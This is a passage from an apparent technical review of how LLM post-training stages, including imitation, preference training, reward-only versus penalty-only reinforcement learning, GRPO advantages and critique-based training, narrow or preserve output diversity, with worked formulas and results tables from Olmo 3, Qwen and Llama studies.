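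Lake and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 before and after its training as a chat assistant. On 434 questions about controversial topics, the chat model's answers were about eleven times as long. The earlier model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model much more often presented both sides. On a separate set of 50 open-ended questions, the researchers looked for content that only the earlier model's answers contained. Answers with a lot of this content tended to be unhelpful, so most of what the chat model left out was probably not useful. However, the researchers used GPT-4 to make these judgments, and it may undervalue unusual answers that some people would find useful.

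The chat model's answers to the same question also became more alike. On the controversial questions, the average vocabulary overlap between two answers rose from 0.17 to 0.36, and repeated answers more often took the same position. Combining points can make one answer more complete, but someone who asks again will still get much the same answer.

Not all of this similarity came from ratings or other training. When Lake and colleagues left the original model unchanged and showed it three example conversations, overlap rose to 0.23 on the controversial questions and from 0.11 to 0.24 on the open-ended ones. Writing in the style of a helpful assistant seems by itself to make answers more alike.

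Merging also works only for answers that fit together. An essay can include two sides of an argument, but a model can't easily combine five poems into one, and a person who wants a name for a character needs the model to choose one. Merging doesn't easily explain the results for Reddit summaries either, because the model had to keep each answer short. For tasks like these, a model can show variety only by giving different answers on different occasions.

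## Where the Olmo 3 models lost diversity during training

Karouzos and colleagues could examine which stages of training made Olmo 3's answers more alike because its developers published a copy of the model after each stage. Comparing only the finished model with its starting version would not have shown which stages were responsible. The researchers tested 13 of these copies, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that included math, coding, summaries, stories and questions about contested topics.

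### Three routes from one base model

The developers trained the same base model further in three ways:

- Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. They imitated worked answers from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then went through preference training and reinforcement learning.
- Instruct models answer directly. They started from the Think model as it stood after imitation, imitated about 2.2 million more examples from a wider range of sources, and then went through their own preference training and reinforcement learning.
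- RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. There were six, with rewards for math, code, following instructions or a mixture.

People had little direct part in the feedback, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about human feedback. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues explain in *Olmo 3* (2025) that the "better" answer in each of Think's preference pairs was the one from a large model and the "worse" one came from a much smaller model, and nobody compared the answers themselves. In reinforcement learning, programs checked math, code and formatting, while another language model scored the chat answers. Because both answers in every preference pair came from other models, reinforcement learning was the only stage that judged Think's own attempts.

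Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt, with about 500 prompts for most tasks, and mainly measured semantic diversity. They removed Think's written reasoning before measuring, so the model could score low even if it reached the same answer by several different arguments.

### Losses at each stage

The table shows the change in semantic diversity at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

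| | Imitation | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of diversity came from training on other models' answers. Nobody had yet marked Think's own attempts right or wrong, so correction of those attempts can't have caused this loss. The developers had discarded some wrong answers from the training data, but the other models had written those.

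Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the use of only two teachers. Ettinger and colleagues included up to 16 different answers to many of the math and coding questions, so having too few answers per question probably wasn't the problem, though 16 answers from one teacher may still be much alike.

The Instruct models started from the Think model after imitation, when it had 38% of the base model's diversity left, and a second round of imitation raised this to 62%. Imitation can therefore widen a model's range as well as narrow it. The wider sources may explain the recovery, although Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that it may partly reflect what happens when any collapsed model is trained further.

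Measuring every loss against the base model also understates how much of the remaining diversity the later stages removed. Preference training removed about a tenth of the diversity that Think still had, but more than a third of what Instruct still had. Karouzos and colleagues believe Think lost less because it had little diversity left. The two routes also used different preference data, and Instruct's included pairs that encouraged short answers, so the data could explain some of the difference.

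Reinforcement learning made Think slightly more varied and Instruct slightly less. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference to the models' starting points and treat the stage as the same in both routes. A similar doubt applies here, because the prompts differed. Ettinger and colleagues list about 105,000 for Think and 172,000 for Instruct, mixed in different proportions. Neither route used a KL penalty, which would have held Think close to its already narrow starting point.

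The averages combine tasks with very different results. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Instruct's preference training restored 21% of the base model's diversity, and reinforcement learning then removed 37%. On most other tasks, reinforcement learning had little effect on Instruct's diversity.

RL-Zero kept its diversity partly because it didn't learn much. Its models solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. But reward greatly improved one version without reducing the total diversity of its programs. With longer training on code, its success rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, rose from 2% to 67%. Its correct programs differed in structure about as much as the base model's did, though they were more alike on the semantic measure.

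Karouzos and colleagues also suggest that specific rewards, such as whether a program runs correctly, reduce a model's diversity more than general rewards do. The original code version of RL-Zero did keep less diversity (88%) than the version rewarded for following instructions (99%). But the version trained with a general mixture of rewards kept only 87%, averaged across their figures, so specificity doesn't explain the pattern well.

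Other Olmo experiments suggest that the pattern of diversity loss depends on how a model is trained. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that diversity in the older OLMo 2 fell at every stage, including reinforcement learning, though it used a different measure. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) gave an Olmo 3 model extra preference training that favored the more unusual of two similarly good answers. The model then produced 33% more distinct answers, so preference training doesn't have to reduce diversity.

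### Whether imitation creates the narrowing or reveals it

Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, which makes unlikely words rarer than at the standard 1.0. This lowered the base model's semantic diversity by about 11%, far less than the 62% that Think lost during imitation. They checked the effect of temperature only on the base model.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) found much the same pattern in larger models in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, using a temperature of 1.0. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of Tulu 3. After imitation training, the average similarity between answers was already above 0.7 for most prompts, and the later stages increased it only modestly. The prompts that produced the most uniform answers after imitation training also tended to do so at the end of training.

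Fortier and colleagues instead think the base model already has strong preferences, which imitation brings out. When they asked base models to complete a sentence that began with a metaphor about time, the answers varied. They then changed only the prompt, putting "Sure! Happy to help." in front, as a chat assistant might. With that change, Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, and Olmo 3 compared it to a thief in 85%.

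Fortier and colleagues also tested whether imitation could teach a new preference. They trained Llama 3.1 on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about time, and the model came to favor rivers as a metaphor for time. Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich made no difference, and 48% of the model's metaphors still used a river. Adding one river example instead made rivers more common. They conclude that imitation can amplify an existing preference but can't introduce a new one, so more varied training examples may not solve the problem.

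Their evidence does not fully support this conclusion. The sandwich did catch on when they repeated it five to seven times, and Olmo 3 imitated millions of examples, not a thousand. A preference in the Olmo 3 base model also might not come from ordinary text, because its developers included instructions and written-out reasoning late in pretraining. Both explanations may be partly right, with the base model supplying habits and the imitation data determining which ones dominate. Under either explanation, most of Think's loss of diversity happened before anyone judged its own answers.

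Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the Think models' answers are alike because the models reason before answering. They made the models answer without reasoning and report that diversity did not recover. That holds for most tasks, but in their results diversity roughly doubled on the three summarization tasks. Quality also fell on those tasks, so some of the extra variety probably came from worse summaries.

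Springer, Advani and colleagues found in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* that the semantic narrowing caused by imitation gets worse with scale, so results from 7-billion-parameter models could understate the loss of diversity in the much larger models that most people use.

### Errors removed and good answers lost

Lake and colleagues defended the loss of diversity as mostly a loss of low-quality content. To see how far errors explain the loss in Olmo 3, Karouzos and colleagues compared the fall in semantic diversity among all answers (Dₐ) with the fall among the correct ones (D꜀), on six sets of problems with checkable answers:

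share from genuine narrowing = (fall in D꜀) / (fall in Dₐ)

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions about format, such as a minimum length. Between the base model and the final Instruct model, diversity among all answers (Dₐ) fell from 0.349 to 0.154, and diversity among acceptable answers (D꜀) fell from 0.333 to 0.155. The drop in D꜀ was 91% as large as the drop in Dₐ (0.178 / 0.195). The base model's acceptable answers were almost as varied as its answers overall, so removing its errors would have reduced diversity only a little. On HumanEval, a coding test, Dₐ fell from 0.411 to 0.093 but D꜀ fell only from 0.123 to 0.091, a drop 10% as large. Most of the base model's variety on that test came from programs that didn't work.

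The table compares the shares that Karouzos and colleagues report with the same calculation for the final Instruct model.

| | Reported share from genuine narrowing | Calculated for Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 83% | 91% |
| Math (three sets) | 57–64% | 60–70% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% | 62% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% | 10% |

Critics of diversity collapse and those who defend it as quality control can therefore both be right, but about different tasks. A programmer who wants working code may be glad to lose the variety that disappeared on HumanEval. But the variety lost on IFEval included responses that followed the instructions, which matters to a user who wants several versions of a letter.

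The reported 38% and the calculated 62% for MBPP conflict, but they add up to 100%, so the study may have mistakenly reported the share due to errors. A separate comparison of program structure supports 62%. The average difference between correct MBPP programs, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.69 for Instruct, while on HumanEval it stayed at 0.59. If 62% is right, HumanEval is the only one of the six sets where removing errors explains most of the loss.

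The HumanEval result is also shaky. The base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems at least once in 16 attempts, so its diversity among correct answers is measured on at most 23 problems. Some of the training data overlapped with the test problems, which could affect both accuracy and diversity.

"Genuine narrowing" isn't always harmful. The IFEval check covers only format, so a rambling letter of the right length counts as correct. Some of the acceptable answers that the models stopped producing may have been poor.

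On math, this loss of diversity limits how much a user can gain by asking the same question repeatedly. One common method is to take the most frequent of 16 answers. On GSM8K, this raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but Think's by less than half a percentage point. Think had less room to improve, so a fairer comparison is between two models that both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. Taking the most frequent answer raised accuracy by 7 percentage points for Think without its reasoning, and by 15 for an RL-Zero model whose correct answers were twice as diverse.

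A model can solve a wider range of problems while its outputs become less varied. Ettinger and colleagues found that preference training lowered Think's entropy but increased its pass@k on problems from a high-school math competition, even with 32 attempts.

### Contested questions and stories

Karouzos and colleagues could not separate errors from good alternatives on open-ended tasks, where the loss of diversity may matter most. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics, both Think and Instruct kept only 22% of the base model's semantic diversity. A language model judge still chose the Think and Instruct answers over the base model's more than 90% of the time.

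The models may not have lost diversity of opinion. In a test for logical contradiction, Think's answers to the same PRISM prompt still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed, much as the base model's did, whereas Instruct's agreed slightly more than they contradicted. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether Think had kept several viewpoints while expressing them in similar ways or was just inconsistent.

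For stories, the effective number of different answers among 16 fell from 6.9 in the base model to 2.6 in both Think and Instruct. But a measure of distinct words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80 for Think, so a reader could see different sentences each time and still get much the same story. Part of this rise may come from better writing, because repetition within a story also lowers the score. On GSM8K, wording became less varied.

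Measures of meaning can also miss similarities between stories. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that the way stories open and the way their emotions rise and fall became more uniform, even in models whose training was designed to preserve diversity. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) followed a larger Olmo model through the same stages and also found that its fiction lost variety in theme, emotion and style.

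The judge preferred stories from Think and Instruct to the base model's about 97% of the time. RL-Zero's stories were as varied as the base model's but won only about half of these comparisons, probably because its training didn't reward good fiction. None of the 13 models wrote stories that were both much better than the base model's and as varied.

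## Rewarding correct answers versus penalizing wrong ones

Reinforcement learning rewarded the Olmo 3 models for good answers and penalized them for bad ones at the same time, so its small net effect on diversity could be the sum of two opposite effects. Zhu and colleagues separated these effects by training one copy of a model only on its correct answers and another only on its wrong ones. The feedback came from a program that checked the answers against known solutions, not from people.

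The main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose earlier training had included a lot of mathematics. It trained on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, making eight attempts at each problem in a batch. Each trained copy then made 256 attempts at every problem in three tests: other MATH problems and two sets from mathematics competitions, AIME 2025 and AMC23. The table shows the percentage of problems solved at least once in k attempts (pass@k). The last column is for GRPO, a standard method that uses both correct and wrong answers.

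| Test and number of attempts | Before training | Rewards only | Penalties only | Both (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 1 | 63.2 | 74.1 | 75.7 | 76.3 |
| MATH, 8 | 88.4 | 84.1 | 90.1 | 88.4 |
| MATH, 256 | 96.9 | 91.2 | 96.9 | 95.5 |
| AIME 2025, 1 | 6.1 | 11.6 | 10.0 | 10.3 |
| AIME 2025, 8 | 17.9 | 18.6 | 24.1 | 24.0 |
| AIME 2025, 256 | 46.7 | 43.3 | 53.3 | 50.0 |
| AMC23, 1 | 41.0 | 62.6 | 60.9 | 61.7 |
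| AMC23, 8 | 78.9 | 77.5 | 83.2 | 80.0 |
| AMC23, 256 | 100 | 92.5 | 100 | 97.5 |

Training only with rewards for correct answers made the model much more accurate on the first attempt, but worse than the untrained model when both had many attempts. The untrained model overtook it at 4 attempts on MATH, 8 on AMC23 and 16 on AIME. The AIME result is weak evidence, because the test has only 30 problems and the gap at 256 attempts is a single problem. Training only with penalties for wrong answers raised first-attempt accuracy about as much, without any loss at 256 attempts.

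Entropy showed the same pattern. It dropped quickly with rewards alone, stayed close to the untrained model's with penalties alone, and fell in between with GRPO. High entropy can come from mistakes, as *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) points out, and *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) found that the training methods that raised entropy most did not produce the best reasoning. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure how much the correct answers differed from one another. But the model trained on penalties kept its entropy while making fewer errors than the untrained model and solving as many problems in 256 tries, so it probably kept most of the variety in its correct answers.

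A second model, Qwen3-4B, can answer with or without reasoning at length first. With its reasoning mode on, it solved 94.5% of MATH problems on the first try. Training it with the mode off, using penalties alone, brought it to 94.0%. Rewards alone did not improve it, and made its results on MATH and AMC23 worse. The model could already solve these problems, and penalizing its errors was enough to bring out that ability.

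Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, argues that RLVR, reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers, can't raise first-try accuracy without making some problems harder to solve. The proof assumes that each of the model's strategies is the only one that works on some problems, so using any strategy less makes those problems harder to solve. A habit that never solves anything, such as a recurring arithmetic error, doesn't fit this assumption, and a model can drop it without making any problem harder. This may be why penalties did so well on MATH, though some problems could still have become harder without changing the average.

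### One update, step by step

A model gives each possible next token a score z, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

π_v = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_w)

Suppose the model has just produced token y. Training raises π_y if the answer was correct (R = +1) and lowers it if the answer was wrong (R = −1). Differentiating the formula above gives the changes in the scores, where η is the step size:

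- for the token it produced: ηR π_y (1 − π_y)
- for every other token v: −ηR π_y π_v

Rewarding an output lowers the scores of all other outputs, including good alternatives, while penalizing it raises their scores, with the largest increases for those that were already likely.

An example that treats whole answers as single tokens shows how this affects acceptable diversity. Suppose A and B are correct, with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.20, and C and D are wrong, with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.05. The step size is 1. If the model gives answer A and is rewarded, the scores of A, B, C and D change by +0.25, −0.10, −0.125 and −0.025. If it gives answer C and is penalized, they change by +0.125, +0.05, −0.1875 and +0.0125. The new probabilities are the old ones multiplied by the exponential of their score changes, then rescaled to sum to 1.

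| | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | D (wrong) | Odds of A over B | U over correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 2.50 | 0.86 |
| After rewarding A | 0.588 | 0.166 | 0.202 | 0.045 | 3.55 | 0.76 |
| After penalizing C | 0.548 | 0.203 | 0.200 | 0.049 | 2.69 | 0.84 |

Either update raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.70 to about 0.75. The reward makes B less likely, although B is correct. The penalty makes B slightly more likely, but A gains more, so the penalty also favors the more common correct answer. In general, penalizing C multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(π_C(π_A − π_B)). This factor equals 1 only if A and B were equally likely to begin with.

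### Why the two kinds of training differ

The example is slightly biased against rewards because the model will sometimes answer B and be rewarded, which lowers the odds of A over B to 1.93. Over many samples, the two kinds of training should have the same effect, since the probabilities of a correct and a wrong answer add up to 1, and raising one is the same as lowering the other.

The numbers in the example confirm this. In practice, Zhu and colleagues, like most developers, divide each update by the probability of the sampled answer, which removes the factor π_y from the formulas above. With rewards only, the logarithm of the odds rises by 0.7 when the model answers A, which it does half the time, and falls by 1.3 when it answers B, which it does a fifth of the time. The average change is 0.35 − 0.26 = 0.09. With penalties only, the logarithm rises by 0.3 when the model answers C or D,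 which it does 30% of the time, so the average change is also 0.09.

The difference must therefore come from how real training departs from this average. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied this in simple choice problems. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves the average update unchanged, but it makes a learner more likely to repeat whatever it has just done. In one simulation, a learner chose between two options worth 1 and 0, and the researchers added 1 to both rewards. The worse option then earned 1, and 5% to 22% of runs got stuck on it, depending on the step size. When the researchers subtracted enough from the rewards in a three-option problem, learners varied their behavior for longer, and all 15 runs ended on the best option.

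A trainer who rewards correct answers also keeps praising the agent after it stops making errors, and chance can then eventually eliminate A or B. A trainer who only penalizes errors stops giving feedback once the errors are gone, so the mixture of A and B stays the same.

The software that produces the attempts can also affect diversity. To avoid odd outputs, many systems never pick the least likely tokens, but the training formulas assume that they might. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) proved in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* that, with this mismatch, adding a constant to every score narrows the model's probabilities and subtracting a constant widens them. The scores in rewards-only training (1 and 0) are those in penalties-only training (0 and −1) plus 1, so the mismatch would make the probabilities narrower under rewards-only training than under penalties-only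 training, which is the direction of the difference that Zhu and colleagues observed.

Wang and colleagues found that a small Qwen model's entropy depended heavily on how training treated answers that ran past the length limit. Entropy rose when those answers counted as failures and fell when they were left out of the updates. The two rules gave nearly the same results when the system could pick any token. Zhu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 during training, so the mismatch may not explain their results. Still, a trainer can't assume that penalties will keep a model's answers varied without checking how the software generates those answers.

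### Likely and unlikely errors

Penalizing C in the example slightly narrowed the model's output, lowering U over all four answers from 0.84 to 0.81. If the most common answer had been the wrong one, penalizing it would have raised U to 0.88.

The reason is that the probability removed from an error goes mostly to answers that were already likely. When the error is the model's favorite, the penalty brings the favorite closer to the rest, so the distribution widens. When the error is a rare answer, the penalty makes it rarer still and the favorite gains, so the distribution narrows. The analysis by Wang and colleagues gives the exact condition. For a small step, penalizing answer a raises the entropy H only if

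u_a > Σ π_v u_v, where u_v = π_v (log π_v + H)

In the example, u is 0.24 for A and negative for the other three answers, and the weighted average on the right is 0.08. Only a penalty on A would widen the distribution. *EntroPIC* (2025) offers a proof that training only on wrong answers raises entropy, but the example shows that this result requires further conditions. Models mostly produce tokens to which they assign high probability, so penalties often fall on those tokens. This may be why entropy usually stays high under penalties.

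Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested this on tokens within answers in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Stronger penalties on the likeliest tokens in wrong answers raised entropy, and stronger penalties on the least likely ones lowered it. Rewards had the opposite effect, so rewarding an unlikely token in a correct answer made the model more varied. In the four-answer example, rewarding B likewise raises overall U from 0.84 to 0.86. However, most rewards go to the answers a model already gives often.

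Another of their tests fits less well. When they increased penalties at the points where the model was most certain of its next token, entropy fell faster, even though the tokens at those points are usually very likely.

Tang and colleagues used their main finding to design a training method that doubles the rewards for unlikely tokens in correct answers and the penalties for likely tokens in wrong ones, then reduces both to normal over 200 steps. Compared with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, it raised average accuracy on five tests by 3.3 to 4.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Entropy also stayed higher, but the accuracy figures don't show whether the model kept more kinds of correct answer.

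### When penalties alone ruin the output

Tang and colleagues also repeated Zhu and colleagues' experiment with three models and a different set of mathematics problems, and the results for penalties were much worse.

| Starting model | Rewards only | Penalties only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | Improved, but less than with both | Improved, but less than with both |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Learned to guess answers without showing any steps | Drifted into garbled text |
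| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Got worse | Got worse |

Even on the first model, which Zhu and colleagues used, penalties alone only matched DAPO at 32 attempts. All three models improved steadily when they trained on both correct and wrong answers.

The two studies agree more than they appear to. Zhu and colleagues also found that performance declined when they trained with penalties alone for hundreds of steps, and Tang and colleagues trained for 300. Penalties may work well at first in a model whose next-best answers are good, then do harm once they have made most of the model's usual outputs unlikely. As Qwen3-8B-Base lost more of its likely continuations, it began to produce nonsensical tokens. These count as diversity when it is measured by entropy, and also by one of Tang and colleagues' own measures, the share of short word sequences that the model had never produced before.

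Penalties can also make good text less likely, because all the tokens in a wrong solution share the same score, including those in correct steps. Zhu and colleagues argue that this does little harm to basics such as grammar, because the factor (1 − π_y) makes the penalty tiny for a token with a probability near 1, such as 0.99. But the factor doesn't protect a correct step that the model takes only half the time. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) shows that if a model's attempts are similar enough and the penalties dominate, an update can make every attempt less likely, even the correct ones.

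Training on stored wrong answers also risks continuing to penalize an answer that the model has almost stopped giving. If the penalty depends on the logarithm of the answer's probability, its slope with respect to that probability grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. *RIFT* (2026) warns that training may then go toward making negligible probabilities even smaller, causing the model to lose useful knowledge.

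Adding a small amount of reward seems to prevent much of this. Zhu and colleagues cut the reward for a correct answer to a tenth of its usual size and kept the penalties at full strength. On MATH, the model then solved 76.6% of problems on the first try and 96.7% within 256 tries, and its performance did not decline with longer training. Tang and colleagues tried several weightings on Qwen2.5-7B-Math and got the best results when rewards had half the weight of penalties.

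The two ratios, 0.1 and 0.5, aren't directly comparable because Zhu and colleagues scaled raw scores of +1 and −1, while Tang and colleagues scaled scores that DAPO had already adjusted based on how many attempts succeeded. Both results support weighting penalties more than rewards, but neither establishes a ratio that would suit other models.

### When a missing reward becomes a penalty

The adjustment in DAPO comes from GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem. If r is the score of an attempt, its adjusted score, or advantage, is

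A = (r − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a model makes eight attempts, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | n/a |

GRPO gives a wrong attempt a negative score whenever another attempt in its group succeeds, even without an explicit penalty for errors. The score is most negative when only one attempt fails. Similarly, a single miss is very informative to an animal whose response has always produced food, although the animal compares the miss with its own past rather than with other attempts made at the same time.

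When the scores come from human ratings, this comparison can penalize good answers. Suppose a reward model gives four summaries 0.81 and another four 0.80. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these into +1 and −1, the same values that four right and four wrong answers would get, even if a reader would accept all eight summaries. Zhu and colleagues similarly note that their distinction between correct and wrong answers does not hold with reward models, because the sign of an adjusted score depends on the other scores in the batch. The effect on entropy does extend beyond mathematics, though. *EAPO* (2026) found that rewards lowered entropy and penalties raised it when a Qwen model trained on open-ended questions.

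GRPO doesn't protect good alternatives even when a checker marks every answer accurately. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, point out that the goal of the training is only to give correct answers, so a model that repeats one correct answer does as well as a model that varies. They calculate that in each update, the logarithm of the odds between two correct answers changes on average by

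η A⁺ K (π₁ − π₂)

where K is the number of attempts and A⁺ is the advantage of a correct one. The more common answer therefore pulls further ahead, and it does so faster as its lead grows. If two answers start out equal, chance decides which one wins. An answer that becomes rare is then unlikely to recover, since an answer with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups of eight.

### When every attempt fails

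In GRPO, when every attempt at a problem fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. An animal in extinction also gets no rewards, but at first it tries a wider range of behavior. GRPO has no equivalent, so repeated failures on a problem don't make the model more likely to try something new.

The attempts in a group often all succeed or all fail. If g attempts succeed independently with probability p, they all get the same result with probability pᵍ + (1 − p)ᵍ. For eight attempts, this is under 1% when p is 0.5, but 66% when p is 0.05 or 0.95. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) reports that even with 16 attempts per problem, every attempt failed in nearly 45% of groups early in training and in about 35% at the end. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that in a run on MATH with eight attempts, 59% of training steps had no signal because the attempts were all right or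 all wrong.

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that models' answers to these unsolved problems became less varied during training. They counted the distinct final answers that two models gave during training and compared these with the answers from the same number of attempts by the untrained models. The models in training gave fewer distinct answers, both overall and on problems they had never solved. Rewards for solved problems had apparently narrowed the models' behavior on the others, whereas extinction makes animals' behavior more varied. The models in training and the untrained models may have had different sets of unsolved problems, because a problem counted as unsolved only until an attempt succeeded.

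*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) suggests how narrowing could spread in this way. A model represents each text internally as a vector (a list of numbers), and these vectors tend to point in similar directions even for unrelated texts. In two small models, the average similarity was 0.61 and 0.66, where 1 means the same direction. An update that makes a token more likely in one context therefore tends to make it more likely in others. As a result, a model may not separate its problems as well as Page and Neuringer's pigeons separated their key colors.

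Training on raw penalties more closely resembles extinction, in which an animal moves away from its usual response. Zhu and colleagues turned off the adjustment for averages in their penalties-only runs, so when all eight attempts at a problem failed, each still scored −1. These scores push the model away from its usual wrong answers and toward others.

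## Written critiques as a guide to new attempts

A written critique, unlike a penalty, can suggest what to try next. In most experiments on training with critiques, the critic is another language model.

### What a score leaves out

In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that two very different comments might both become a score of 0.8. One might call an answer correct but repetitive, while the other calls an answer short but full of typing errors. Training on the scores would treat the two answers as equally good, without indicating that the first needs cutting and the second needs proofreading.

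Luo and colleagues trained a Qwen model on the comments themselves. The model answered questions, GPT-5-nano commented on the answers, and the researchers trained the model to reproduce each answer from a prompt containing the question and the comment. To get good answers afterward, they put a favorable comment in front of a new question. After a second stage with fresh answers and comments, the model's average accuracy on five math tests was 38.7%, up from 27.0% before training. GRPO, using scores from GPT-5-nano, reached 38.4%.

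The model also kept a wide range of good and bad behavior. On one set of math problems, it got 68.5% right after a favorable comment and 17.1% after a harsh one. When the comment mentioned unnecessary code, 74% of its answers contained code, compared with 23% after the favorable comment. A standard chat version of the same model answered much the same way whatever the comment was. The comments seem to work like the key colors in Page and Neuringer's experiments, which let a pigeon keep two ways of behaving and switch between them depending on the color.

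### Training on attempts and revisions

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, combine critiques with scores in a method called Critique-GRPO. They first trained a Qwen model with scores alone, after which it still failed all four attempts on 29% of the training questions. The researchers then asked it to revise those failed answers using one of three kinds of critique.

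| Critique | Correct revisions | Questions solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect" | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| "Incorrect," plus the right final answer | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| Step-by-step critique by GPT-4o | 36.5% | 55.4% |

Explanations helped a great deal, while knowing the final answer made no difference. But some of these explanations did much more than identify the error. In the researchers' example, about a sphere inside a cone, the critique also outlines a correct method and gives the answer, so it is close to a reference answer.

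Critique-GRPO builds such revisions into training:

1. The model makes seven attempts at a question. Each scores 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and gets a critique.
2. If all seven fail, the model revises them with the critiques in its prompt.
3. One revision joins the seven attempts, a correct one if there is any.
4. The model trains on all eight answers.

The model sees the critique when it writes the revision, but training makes that revision more likely in response to the question alone. As in ordinary GRPO, seven failed attempts alone would provide no learning signal. Adding one correct revision raises the group's average score to 1/8, so the revision gets an advantage of +0.875 and each failed attempt gets −0.125.

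A revision may contain steps that the model would hardly ever take unaided, and the method gives these extra weight. It multiplies the update for each token in a revision by

γp / (p + γ)²

where p is the token's current probability and γ is 0.1. The multiplier is 0.25 for a token with a probability of 0.1, but only 0.09 for one with a probability of 0.9.

The critique-based method averaged 47.1% accuracy on eight tests, compared with 42.7% for the better of two score-only methods. When the researchers added its parts one at a time, training on a randomly chosen revision added 0.6 percentage points, preferring correct revisions added another 0.7, and giving extra weight to unlikely tokens added another 3.1. The critiques therefore helped mainly when training emphasized what was new in the revisions.

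### Early peaks in entropy

Entropy stayed higher under Critique-GRPO than under either score-only method. It peaked in the first 200 of 400 training steps, then declined. Zhang and colleagues think the peaks came from revisions that differed greatly from the model's first attempts, and that the decline came as the model absorbed them.

This fits the finding by Tang and colleagues that rewarding unlikely tokens raises entropy while rewarding likely ones lowers it. A new solution starts out unlikely, so rewarding it widens the model's output at first. Once the solution is common, more reward narrows the output. The decline could mean that the model had mastered several new solutions or that it had settled on one. The extra weight on unlikely tokens may also explain some of the difference in entropy, because the researchers compared their complete method, which includes that weighting, with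 score-only training.

Bad critiques can raise entropy too. When Zhang and colleagues swapped "correct" and "incorrect" in the critiques' conclusions, entropy rose sharply and performance then fell. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models trained on critiques may learn to follow them even when they are wrong. Entropy also rose sharply, and performance suffered, when revisions made up more than one-eighth of the training group.

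Pass@k is better evidence, because random or mistaken answers don't raise it. In one version of the experiment, Qwen3-8B trained on critiques it wrote itself. It then solved more problems than a GRPO-trained copy on two competition tests, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, across the range from 1 to 256 attempts. The lead at 256 attempts suggests that training on critiques increased the number of problems the model could solve. However, each test has only 30 problems, and an experiment with self-critique doesn't show how an outside critic would affect the range of problems a model can solve.

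### Pooling several failures

A critique of one failed attempt leaves out what the model could learn from its other failures. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents GOLF, a method that pools those failures. For chat and writing tasks, a large Qwen model scores and critiques eight attempts at each prompt. The model in training then receives all the failed attempts and their critiques together, and writes eight revisions.

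If the average score of the original attempts is below 1/8, GOLF replaces one failed attempt with a randomly chosen successful revision. When scores are 0 or 1, this happens only if all eight attempts failed. This selective rule performed 27% better than a version that inserted a revision into every group. GOLF also trains the model to write better revisions.

To see what pooling adds, Huang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write four revisions for each of 500 math problems it had failed four times. The last column is calculated from their results.

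| What the model saw | Problems solved | Correct revisions | Correct revisions per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that its answer was wrong | 0% | 0% | n/a |
| Other failed attempts | 18.8% | 6.7% | 1.4 |
| A critique of its answer | 27.6% | 17.0% | 2.5 |
| Both | 30.4% | 17.6% | 2.3 |

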